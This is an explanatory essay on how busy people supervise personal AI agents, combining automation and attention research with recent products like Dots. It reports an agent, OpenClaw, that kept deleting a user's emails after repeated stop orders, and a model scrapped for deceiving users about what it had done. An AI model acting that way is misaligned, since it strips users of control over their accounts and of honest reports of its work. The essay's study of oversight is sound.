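# Supervising an AI agent while busy with your own work

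## What it means to supervise an agent while doing your own work

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for one user, using that user's accounts, files or devices. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. People give agents errands and parts of their jobs so they can work on a primary task, which is the work they do themselves while the agent runs.

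The user is still responsible for the result. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the user pays for it. The user therefore has to do some supervision alongside the primary task, which means noticing what the agent does, understanding it, judging whether it is right and, where needed, correcting or stopping it. Can anyone do that while absorbed in other work? Engineers and psychologists were asking a version of this question about chemical plants and cockpits decades before language models existed.

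### What the agent does, step by step

Suppose a user has a report due at five. At two o'clock she asks her agent to archive the mail that needs no answer, draft replies to the rest, and book a train and one hotel night for next Tuesday's client meeting in Leeds. The agent has access to her mail, calendar and a stored payment card. She goes back to the report while it works.

The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and software that turns some of that text into actions. The model receives the request and a description of the tools it may use, such as a mail search or a web browser. It drafts a plan and picks one action. The software carries out that action and adds the result (a list of messages, a picture of a booking page) to the model's input, which the model uses to pick the next action. OpenAI describes a model that operates a computer through screen, mouse and keyboard,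 clicking, scrolling and typing until it "decides that the task is completed or user input is needed", so both conditions for stopping depend on the model's own judgement.

The model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

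Suppose the client has moved the meeting to Wednesday in a second email, but the agent has read only the first and books the hotel for Monday night. The payment goes through, a confirmation arrives, and the agent reports that the trip is arranged. This is a silent fault, an error that sets off no warning and looks like success.

### Approving, watching, reviewing

The user could catch the error in the hotel date before, during or after the booking. She can make the agent send an approval request, a message asking for permission before it takes an action. She can watch the steps as they happen and interrupt if something looks wrong. Or she can let the agent finish and review the work at six o'clock.

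Approval lets her catch a mistake before it does damage, but each request interrupts her work on the report and shows her one step out of context. A request to book a non-refundable room for Monday night looks reasonable to someone who has forgotten the second email. Watching the agent gives her the context but takes attention she wanted for the report. Reviewing its work afterward leaves her afternoon uninterrupted and works well for draft replies and archived mail, which she can still fix in the evening. It comes too late for a sent message or a non-refundable room.

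How a user supervises an agent also depends largely on where it runs. In the foreground, the agent works in a window the user has open, so its steps are visible to her whether or not she follows them. In the background, it works in a hidden tab or on a remote computer, and she learns of its progress from notifications or by opening a panel. She can approve its actions in either case, but she watches a background agent only occasionally.

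OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page lists several safeguards, including a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites. On the same page, OpenAI says that the safeguards do not remove every risk and that monitoring the agent remains important. Asking users to monitor the agent was reasonable while runs were short. In Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), the testers recalled that automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser had tended to stop after a few minutes. ChatGPT Work, the tool they were writing about, came out in July 2026, and OpenAI said that it could stay with a project for hours. Hardly anyone will watch for that long, and a user who did would have been better off doing the job herself.

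### Where the worry comes from

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did the most to establish the term "supervisory control" for this arrangement. In his definition, a person programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs the control loop, sensing the process and adjusting it without waiting for the person. This is useful for operating a robot arm at a distance. If a signal takes seconds to reach the arm, the operator can't steer it directly, so they send a goal and the machine handles the fine movements.

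Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Our user did her planning and teaching in one typed paragraph. She hoped to skip the monitoring, and she receives information only when she looks, not continually.

"Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of what goes wrong when people supervise automation. Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial processes, argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check that the automatic system works and take over when it doesn't, though nobody chose these duties because people are good at them. The paper challenged a belief then common among designers that people are slow and unreliable, so a good design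 removes them.

People are poor at this checking. Laboratory studies had already found that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge saw a worse problem. A company installs the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check that it is controlling the process well. If the computer processes more variables, faster, than a person can, the operator can't retrace its decisions in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. A capable controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift, so the readings don't move until it can no longer compensate.

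Taking over is no easier, because an operator who has spent months watching loses skill at the controls without practice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people build it by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has to make decisions without that preparation. Alarms go off when something unusual has happened, so taking over also requires more than ordinary skill. The first supervisors of automated plants could cope because they had once run the process by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

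This leads to the best-known of the ironies, that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because its operators get the least practice. The paper's remedies include regular periods of hands-on work, simulator training, and better displays and alarms. Bainbridge was not arguing for a return to manual control.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. They contend that prolonged use of these systems wears down the abilities that oversight depends on, and that current products do little to prevent this. Their position paper reviews other people's studies, and much of its evidence concerns chatbots and software developers working with coding agents, so the case for someone who delegates an inbox still rests partly on analogy.

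### A supervisor without the job

The analogy understates the user's difficulty, because a pilot or plant operator supervises for a living. The employer pays for that attention, trains the person in a simulator, writes procedures for the likely failures and usually puts a colleague in the next seat. The user with the report has none of this support. Supervision is not her job, and her deadline pushes her to attend to the report instead of the agent.

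She also wants the result, so when she is told the trip is arranged, she has little wish to question it. She delegated the travel in order to stop thinking about it, and every minute of checking reduces that benefit. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who pursues a goal with the system while also granting permissions, assessing the accuracy and safety of its steps, and foreseeing their consequences. The information needed for these tasks arrives faster than anyone can properly review it, and users who face a stream of approval requests tend to stop reading them closely.

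In other respects she is better placed than the pilot. Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent sorting mail can usually stop for an hour while she works out what is wrong, with no harm beyond the delay. Most of what it does in an inbox can also be undone, and nobody knows better than she does which clients matter and which newsletters she reads. These advantages depend on her finding out about a problem in time and on the agent stopping when she tells it to.

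### The inbox that would not wait

In February 2026 an AI agent failed to stop deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a post concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Yue had been trying out the agent, an open-source one called OpenClaw. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had gained Yue's trust on small tasks by handling a test inbox well for weeks. Yue then had it work on the real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to".

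The agent began deleting. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's posts on a weblog and transcribed the screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on. Yue told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from the phone and ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue said that only killing all the processes on that machine had ended it. The agent replied that it had violated the instruction and promised it would not happen again.

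Yue attributed the failure to compaction: the real inbox was far larger than the test one, so its text overflowed the agent's context window, and the summary that replaced it left out the instruction to wait. This fits how such systems work, though it is Yue's own diagnosis. It would also explain why weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox didn't predict what happened on the real one, since a small inbox might never have triggered compaction.

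One incident cannot show how often agents do this, but it does show where supervision broke down. Yue, who has more expertise than nearly any user, saw the deletions as they were happening and knew within minutes that they were wrong, but no stop command worked from where Yue was standing. The user in the example, whose phone was face down beside her keyboard, might not have learned of the deletions until she had sent the report.

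### What always-on agents ask of their users

Makers of AI agents have long promised that users can step in. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said that the system would request permission before consequential actions and that users could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. Those promises suited an agent that worked on one errand at a time, but the products of late 2026 start work without being given a task.

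OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026, a few weeks after Meta released a rival called Muse. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel as the first uses, so the afternoon described above is close to the advertised case. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan.

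OpenAI asks users to do some of the supervising before a Dot starts work. They set goals and define what it may do on its own, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026). They can also write Custom Rules, which Keverenge explains can require approval for particular actions or block them. A Dot uses read-only tools for research it begins unprompted, and it leaves password changes to the user. Once work is under way, users approve purchases. They can also monitor, stop or redirect background tasks in an activity view, but they have to remember to open it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes this view as part of the December redesign.

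Dots also start tasks that nobody assigned. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The service is attractive, but the approval request may be the first the user hears of the task. With the Leeds trip, she at least knew what she had asked for and could check the booking against it.

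Other actions leave little to check. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton, a journalist who tested Dots before the launch and was impressed, had one that declined a radio invitation because it clashed with the calendar. If the calendar entry had been out of date, the only sign of the mistake would have been that the programme went ahead without Newton. In such cases the user depends on the agent's account of its work, which can be false. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned.

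### Five abilities

Supervision can fail at several points, as the hotel in Leeds shows. The user has to notice the booking while her mind is on the report. She has to understand which email the agent relied on and that the train depends on the same wrong date. She has to judge whether the booking is a mistake or a sensible choice she had not thought of, and whether to interrupt a half-written paragraph to deal with it. Then she has to step in, which requires a working control and enough time before the cancellation deadline.

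Each of these four depends on the one before it, since she cannot judge a booking she never noticed. But they fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help the next. A clearer notification on Yue's phone, for example, would not have affected the stop command.

The fifth ability, keeping the skill to do the other four, matters over a longer period. The user can spot a bad itinerary now because she has booked dozens herself, and she can tell an important email from a routine one because she has been reading them all. If the agent takes over both jobs for good, she stops getting that practice, and unused skills tend to fade.

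## How a busy person divides attention between work and agent

The user with the report can catch the wrong hotel date only if she looks at what the agent is doing, and each look takes her eyes and mind off her writing. Pilots similarly have to divide their attention between their instruments and the window. Researchers have recorded pilots' eye movements for decades to learn what they look at and what they neglect.

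### What draws a look

Much of that work went into a model called SEEV, after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. The model estimates the probability that a person will look at a given area, such as a dial or a window, as a weighted sum:

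P(look) = w₁ · salience − w₂ · effort + w₃ · expectancy + w₄ · value

Salience is how strongly an event catches the eye. In the NASA software it runs from 1, for a change that adds no brightness, to 4, for flashing. Effort is the work of moving the eyes to an area, and it is the only factor that lowers the probability of looking there. Expectancy is how often something changes in the area. A pilot in turbulence keeps checking the horizon line on the attitude indicator because it keeps moving, but seldom checks the altimeter during a steady descent.

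Value is how important the information is, or how bad it would be to miss it, and it depends on what the person is trying to do. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has a weight of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has a weight of 0.2. The front window matters most for avoiding collisions, so it has a value of 0.5, while the main flight display has a value of only 0.08.

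When the agent runs in a hidden tab, nothing on the user's screen changes if it books the wrong night, so salience is close to zero. Checking on it takes a click and some reading, and each quiet half hour lowers her expectation of finding anything new. Value is also low while she writes. If the report has nine-tenths of her concern and the trip one-tenth, a panel that bears only on the trip cannot score above 0.1. The client meeting matters a great deal, but she isn't working on it at that moment.

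SEEV has predicted attention well in cockpits. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their attention in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747. For AI agents, SEEV is so far only a way to think about how users divide their attention. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Calm Agent*, a position paper on agents that run in the background while the user does other work. An agent's task may last for hours and get a few seconds of the user's attention at a time.

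Researchers have run experiments on expectancy since at least the 1960s, when John Senders had five students watch a bank of dials. The faster a pointer moved, the more often they looked at it. In *Visual sampling processes revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the experiment with 86 students, who watched six dials in seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The results closely resembled Senders's. Using a modern eye tracker, they also found that the chance of a look depended on the pointer's position and speed at that moment.

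A person watching a dial can sensibly check it again sooner when the pointer is near its limit than when it is in the middle of its range. An agent's activity panel rarely gives a similar sign of when to look again. For example, the line "searching for hotels in Leeds" looks the same whether the agent has the right night or the wrong one.

Eisma and colleagues also recount a study in which Paul Fitts and colleagues observed 40 pilots landing aircraft and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at whatever moved fastest. Nobody could check, because Fitts's team had not recorded how the pointers moved. If Moray was right, people may neglect a source that matters a lot but seldom changes. They could miss a personal agent's serious mistakes for the same reason, since these are rare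 and brief. For example, a wrong date may go through in a few seconds after an hour of harmless archiving.

### Leaving a task half done

To check an agent, the user has to stop thinking about her own work as well as look away from it. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, extended the ideas behind SEEV to this choice between tasks. They combined 31 experiments and found that people who could either continue a task or switch to another stayed with the current one about 60% of the time. People choosing between an easier and a harder task picked the easier one 63% of the time.

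Interest, priority and a noticeable reminder also make the waiting task more attractive, though there is less evidence for these. In experiments from the same laboratory, people favored an easy task that was hard to overlook over one they rated more interesting and more important. Most of the studies used simple tasks with choices about a second apart, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how someone in the middle of a paragraph would behave. The direction of the effects is more useful, because checking on an agent is dull, takes some working out, and comes with no reminder unless the software provides one.

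Under enough load, people may stop switching between tasks altogether. Wickens and colleagues cite the crew of an L-1011 airliner who became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude, even though the altimeter was in front of them, and crashed into the Everglades.

### What steady automation does to a busy monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, established complacency as a research subject with an experiment on people who had too much to do. The 40 participants flew a simulator on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

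Each participant flew four 30-minute sessions. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, which here means checking automation less often than its real error rate warrants.

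Participants also did the monitoring task alone, without the tracking and fuel tasks. They then caught the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So people could recognize the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention and they had no new reason to check the automation. The sessions lasted only half an hour, which is about the limit older studies had found for watching a quiet display, so the result doesn't show that people would monitor well for a whole afternoon.

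People's carelessness seems to have depended on how constant the routine's performance was as well as how reliable it was, since the constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout. The variable group kept meeting stretches in which the routine failed more often, which may have kept them suspicious. An agent that handles a test inbox smoothly for weeks, as Summer Yue's did, has no such stretches.

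Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the related habit of relying on an automated aid's advice even when it is wrong or incomplete. Such instructions would include a help page that asks users to keep monitoring their agent.

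### How often should she look?

To judge whether a user is complacent, we need an idea of how often she should check her agent. A simple model can illustrate this, though it is not a finding. Suppose she checks the agent every T seconds, and each check takes s seconds away from her work. Checking then takes up a fraction s/T of her working time.

Errors arrive at random at a rate of r per second, and each one does c worth of damage for every second it goes unnoticed. An error is as likely to arrive just after a look as just before the next one, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, T/2. That adds rcT/2, and the total cost per second is

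s/T + rcT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2s/(rc))

Suppose a look takes 20 seconds, including the time to find her place in the report again. Suppose also that the agent makes one error an hour, and that a second of unnoticed error is as bad for her as losing a second of her own time, so c = 1. She should then look about every six minutes. The table shows how this interval changes when one assumption changes.

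| Case | Best interval | Average time an error goes unnoticed | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second look, one error an hour | 6.3 min | 3.2 min | 6.3 min |
| A tenth as many errors | 20 min | 10 min | 2 min |
| Each look costs 2 minutes | 15.5 min | 7.7 min | 15.5 min |
| Each look catches only half the errors present | 3.7 min | 5.5 min | 11 min |

A more reliable agent needs fewer looks, but the right interval between them grows only with the square root of the improvement. If the agent makes a tenth as many errors, the interval should grow about threefold. A user who stretches it tenfold, to a little over an hour, is complacent even though the agent has improved, because she loses about 74% more in total to checks and errors than she needs to.

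The time each check takes matters as much as the error rate. If a check takes two minutes because she has to reopen and reread a conversation, supervision and undetected errors together take up a quarter of every hour, and she might as well book the train herself.

The model fails for irreversible actions because it assumes that damage builds up while an error goes unnoticed, as it does when an agent misfiles mail all afternoon. A non-refundable room costs its full price, H, the moment the agent pays. Such errors add rH per second however often she looks, so their cost doesn't depend on T, and looking more often only takes up more of her time. She has to check before the payment, or something has to prevent the agent from paying. Many real actions can be reversed for a limited time. If she can cancel the room free of charge until six o'clock, one look at half past five is enough, and looking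 earlier as well saves nothing more on that booking.

Irreversible actions may be a small part of what agents do, but a busy agent can still take several in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls in an afternoon would take about four irreversible actions. Almost half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo, so an agent whose job is to send messages and pay for things would presumably take more.

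### When looking rarely is good judgement

Moray thought researchers were too quick to find complacency. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They objected that people with several things to watch must look away from each some of the time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss things.

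The table shows this: a user with the more reliable agent who looks every 20 minutes, as she should, still leaves the average error unnoticed for ten minutes. Anyone who considered only how late she found the error would call her careless. To distinguish complacency from good sampling, researchers have to count how often people look instead of how many errors they miss, and compare that with how often an ideal observer would look, given the real error rate and the harm from looking too often or too rarely. The 1993 result is incomplete by this standard because it is based on how many failures people detected.

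Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, made this kind of comparison by working out the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and applying it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In the researchers' model, the best strategy was also the same at every level of reliability, whereas in the illustration above fewer errors justify longer gaps between looks. Whether a person counts as complacent therefore depends partly on how much weight a researcher gives to looks and misses.

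People can also look too often. In the experiment in *Supervisory sampling and control*, each sample carried a penalty, yet participants avoided long intervals between samples even when the best strategy called for them. Senders's students looked too much at the slowest of six dials and too little at the fastest. In both experiments, however, watching or predicting was the participants' only task. Someone with a deadline on another task has less reason to check too often.

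Sometimes less effort is also the right response to a machine. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people tried less hard when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy there was to leave those cases entirely to the AI and send people only the uncertain ones. This works if the AI is confident mainly when it is right. But an agent that has booked a trip for the wrong night reports that the trip is arranged in the same tone it would use if the date were right.

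Moray's defence works less well for the user with an agent, because she doesn't know r. She estimates it from the errors she has found, which leaves out silent faults. The less she looks, the fewer errors she finds and the better the agent seems, so she has reason to look even less. The error rate can also change without any sign, as may have happened when Yue's agent moved from a small inbox to a large one. A user can therefore reason well from what she has seen and still check far less than the real error rate warrants. Agent makers could measure this gap by logging how often users open the activity view and auditing a sample of finished runs for errors.

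### What people do while an agent runs

People who use agents every day don't check on them at regular intervals. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 such people at one large technology company: four software engineers, four designers and four researchers. The interviewers asked each person to walk through particular recent waits of between 15 seconds and several minutes, rather than describe their general habits.

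Ten of the 12 people said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent search the wrong folder. But watching mostly felt like wasted time, and the running record of the agent's steps was hard to follow. One person without a technical background could not evaluate the record at all and said, "I basically trust it". Another said they missed the moment a run finished "all the time", even while watching for it.

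Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work during a wait, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They often stayed away longer than they meant to, partly because nobody could tell how long a run would take. One person said it could be anything from five seconds to an hour, which makes it hard to choose a task to fill the wait or decide when to come back.

These accounts suggest that the last row of the table may be more realistic than the first. If an unreadable record hides half the errors from each check, the user should check more often, but it also makes each check harder, and most people would respond by checking less. Twelve interviews with experienced staff at one company can't show how common any of this is. Those staff were also waiting during short pauses in a project they were already working on, while the user with the report has left the agent's task altogether.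 Pu and colleagues used the interviews to design Sidecar, a side chat for people who are waiting.

Anthropic's figures cover far more people, but in less detail. They come from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

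Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Its data on why people interrupted fit this interpretation fairly well. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users were evidently watching the agent, which habit would not explain, since users who had merely stopped caring about approval requests would have no reason to interrupt more often.

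Anthropic raises several other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings push new users towards approving each step, so part of the shift may just be people changing a setting they dislike. The largest gap is that nobody counted the errors users missed. An interruption rate of 9% could mean that users caught nearly every error or only a small fraction, and without the real error rate Anthropic cannot tell whether users were sampling well or were complacent.

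Most of these turns were also too short to test a user's vigilance. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked every six minutes would usually find the agent already finished. Only the longest turns resemble a task handed off for the afternoon. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and by summer 2026 OpenAI was selling an agent that could work for hours.

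Anthropic points out that software also suits this style of supervision because a programmer can run the code, compare versions and review everything before release. Where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work, Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower or to take another form. Checking the Leeds booking takes no special expertise, but there is no automated test for it. The user has to open the panel and remember, while concentrating on the report, that the meeting is now on Wednesday.

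## Losing track of what the agent is doing

When the user looks up from her report at half past three and opens the panel, she sees a line about a hotel in Leeds and still has to work out from it whether the trip is going well. Researchers call the knowledge she needs situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. People who let a machine do a task for them tend to lose some of this knowledge and may then do badly when they have to step in, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

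### Perception, comprehension, projection

The engineer Mica Endsley formally defined situation awareness in 1988, and in 1995 she published the model that most later research uses. The model has three levels, and each depends on the one before.

Perception means noticing the relevant facts. For the user, the relevant facts are that the agent has opened an email from the client and paid for a room in Leeds on Monday night.

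Comprehension means relating those facts to each other and to her goals. The client has since moved the meeting to Wednesday, so the room is for the wrong night. The agent took the train date from the same email, so the train is for the wrong day too.

Projection means foreseeing what happens next. Here, that means foreseeing that one of the replies the agent still has to draft will probably tell the client that she arrives on Tuesday, and that free cancellation of the room ends at six.

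Some accidents begin when people fail to notice that something is wrong. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position, and all but one of the people on board died. According to Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems* (1997), the system that should have warned the crew did not work, and they had not checked the flaps and slats themselves.

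The user is more likely to fail at comprehension. The line in her panel, "Leeds, Monday, one night", is accurate. She can recognize the mistake only by connecting the line to an email she read at lunch, so she can read everything the agent shows her and still miss it. Most silent faults are probably of this kind.

### Measuring awareness by stopping the clock

It is hard to measure what someone understands while they are busy. Asking people to rate their own awareness mostly measures their confidence, and a user who has forgotten the second email still feels well informed. Performance depends on skill and luck as well as awareness, so it can't measure awareness on its own.

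In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at random moments, hide the displays and ask participants about the situation at that point. They then check the answers against the simulator's record.

Kaber and Endsley tested 30 students, who had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. A computer's help varied over ten levels, from none to full automation. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the simulation froze three times and the students answered questions on perception, comprehension and projection. In the other two, the automation stopped three times, and the students did all the work themselves for a minute each time. The study therefore measured awareness separately from how people coped with a failure.

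The same method would work for a personal agent. The researcher would blank the user's screen at, say, 3:15 and ask her what the agent is doing, which email it took the meeting date from, and which of its next steps she could still undo.

A freeze tests memory, though, so a user who can't recall the date of the booking gets no credit even if she could find it in five seconds. That is fair to a pilot, who may have no time to look anything up, but too strict for someone whose agent can wait while she reads.

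### When the navigation aid failed

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published what became the standard experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The researchers varied how much of the decision the system took over.

Some participants worked without automation. Others received a recommendation from the system but chose and acted themselves. At the next level, the system acted on its own choice once the participant agreed, and at the level above that, it acted unless the participant vetoed the choice. Under full automation, the system decided and acted while the participant only watched. A personal agent can work in most of these ways. For example, it can suggest hotels, ask before it books one, or book one and leave the user to object.

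When the expert system failed and everyone had to decide unaided, people who had been relying on it took longer, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The problem was worst after full automation and less severe for people who had kept some part in the decisions.

When asked about the situation, they could still report the facts on the display, so they had evidently been looking at it. But they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the task.

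Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People who have to choose a route must compare the options, which helps them understand the situation, but they can skip that comparison when they watch a program choose. Similarly, a passenger sees the same streets as the driver but often can't find the way alone the next day.

These participants had no other task, and complacency doesn't explain their trouble, because their perception was intact. So even a user who set aside her report to watch the agent all afternoon might understand the trip less well than if she had booked it herself.

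However, the harm Endsley and Kiris measured was delay. Extra seconds can be fatal in a cockpit, but they hardly matter to someone who has until six o'clock to cancel a room. She would have more reason to worry if the experiment had shown that people made wrong decisions.

### Gains in routine work, losses at failure

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested whether more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

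The experiments ranged from air traffic control to fault-finding in process plants and had few measures in common, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, for each experiment and averaged the values. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation raised the result and −1 if every step up lowered it.

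| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Because they are based on ranks, they show how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

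The result for awareness is the least certain for our purposes. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, one of them by Endsley and Kaber. The average effect was only just statistically significant.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked at where the damage began, dividing automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Six of the experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that went on to select an action. When automation also selected the action, average routine performance rose to +0.68 and average performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second average is based on little data.

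The boundary between offering options and choosing one fits what Endsley and Kiris found, since a person who still has to choose has to keep thinking. For the user, this means that an agent that lists three hotels near the client's office, with dates and prices, is safer than one that picks a hotel and pays for it. But most of the appeal of personal agents is that they can choose and act for the user.

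Onnasch and colleagues saw no difference in the trade-off whether people had one task or several, although one might expect it to be worse for people with several things to do at once. Four of the 18 experiments gave people a single task, and most of the others gave them two or three. With so few experiments, the researchers could easily have missed a difference, and none of the experiments resembled an afternoon of writing with an agent in another tab.

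### Does the concept explain anything?

In 2004, the accident researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept of situation awareness itself. They counted it and complacency among what they called folk models, familiar labels that seem to explain a failure but only rename it. They argued that such explanations are circular, so no accident could prove them wrong. For example, an investigator says that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness, and the evidence that they had lost it is that they flew into a hill.

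Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from the performance it is meant to explain. A pilot's answer about the aircraft's altitude, for example, is right or wrong whatever happens afterwards. Researchers can therefore test the concept by checking whether people who answer badly before a failure also cope badly with it.

This reply seems right for experiments with freezes, but it doesn't apply to accident reports that infer lost awareness from the crash. It applies only partly to the 2014 meta-analysis, because Onnasch and colleagues also counted certain errors, such as following an aid's wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. That is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel described.

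Researchers also disagree about how well the measures predict performance. A later review found a strong link, but critics pointed out that it included only positive and statistically significant correlations, which guarantees a strong average. Saying that the user "lost awareness" of her agent therefore explains less than naming the fact she lacked, which was that the agent had not read the second email.

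### Experts in a simulated nuclear plant

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who design and test control rooms, accept that more automation can leave students worse off in simple tasks, but doubt that the same holds for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it fell.

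Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, discuss their own data from realistic nuclear plant simulators. In one study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined each one, they concluded that the expected losses were absent.

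Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports the experiment that caused the argument. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised system that did varying amounts of the work. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the predicted drop in workload nor the predicted harm to performance when the automation failed.

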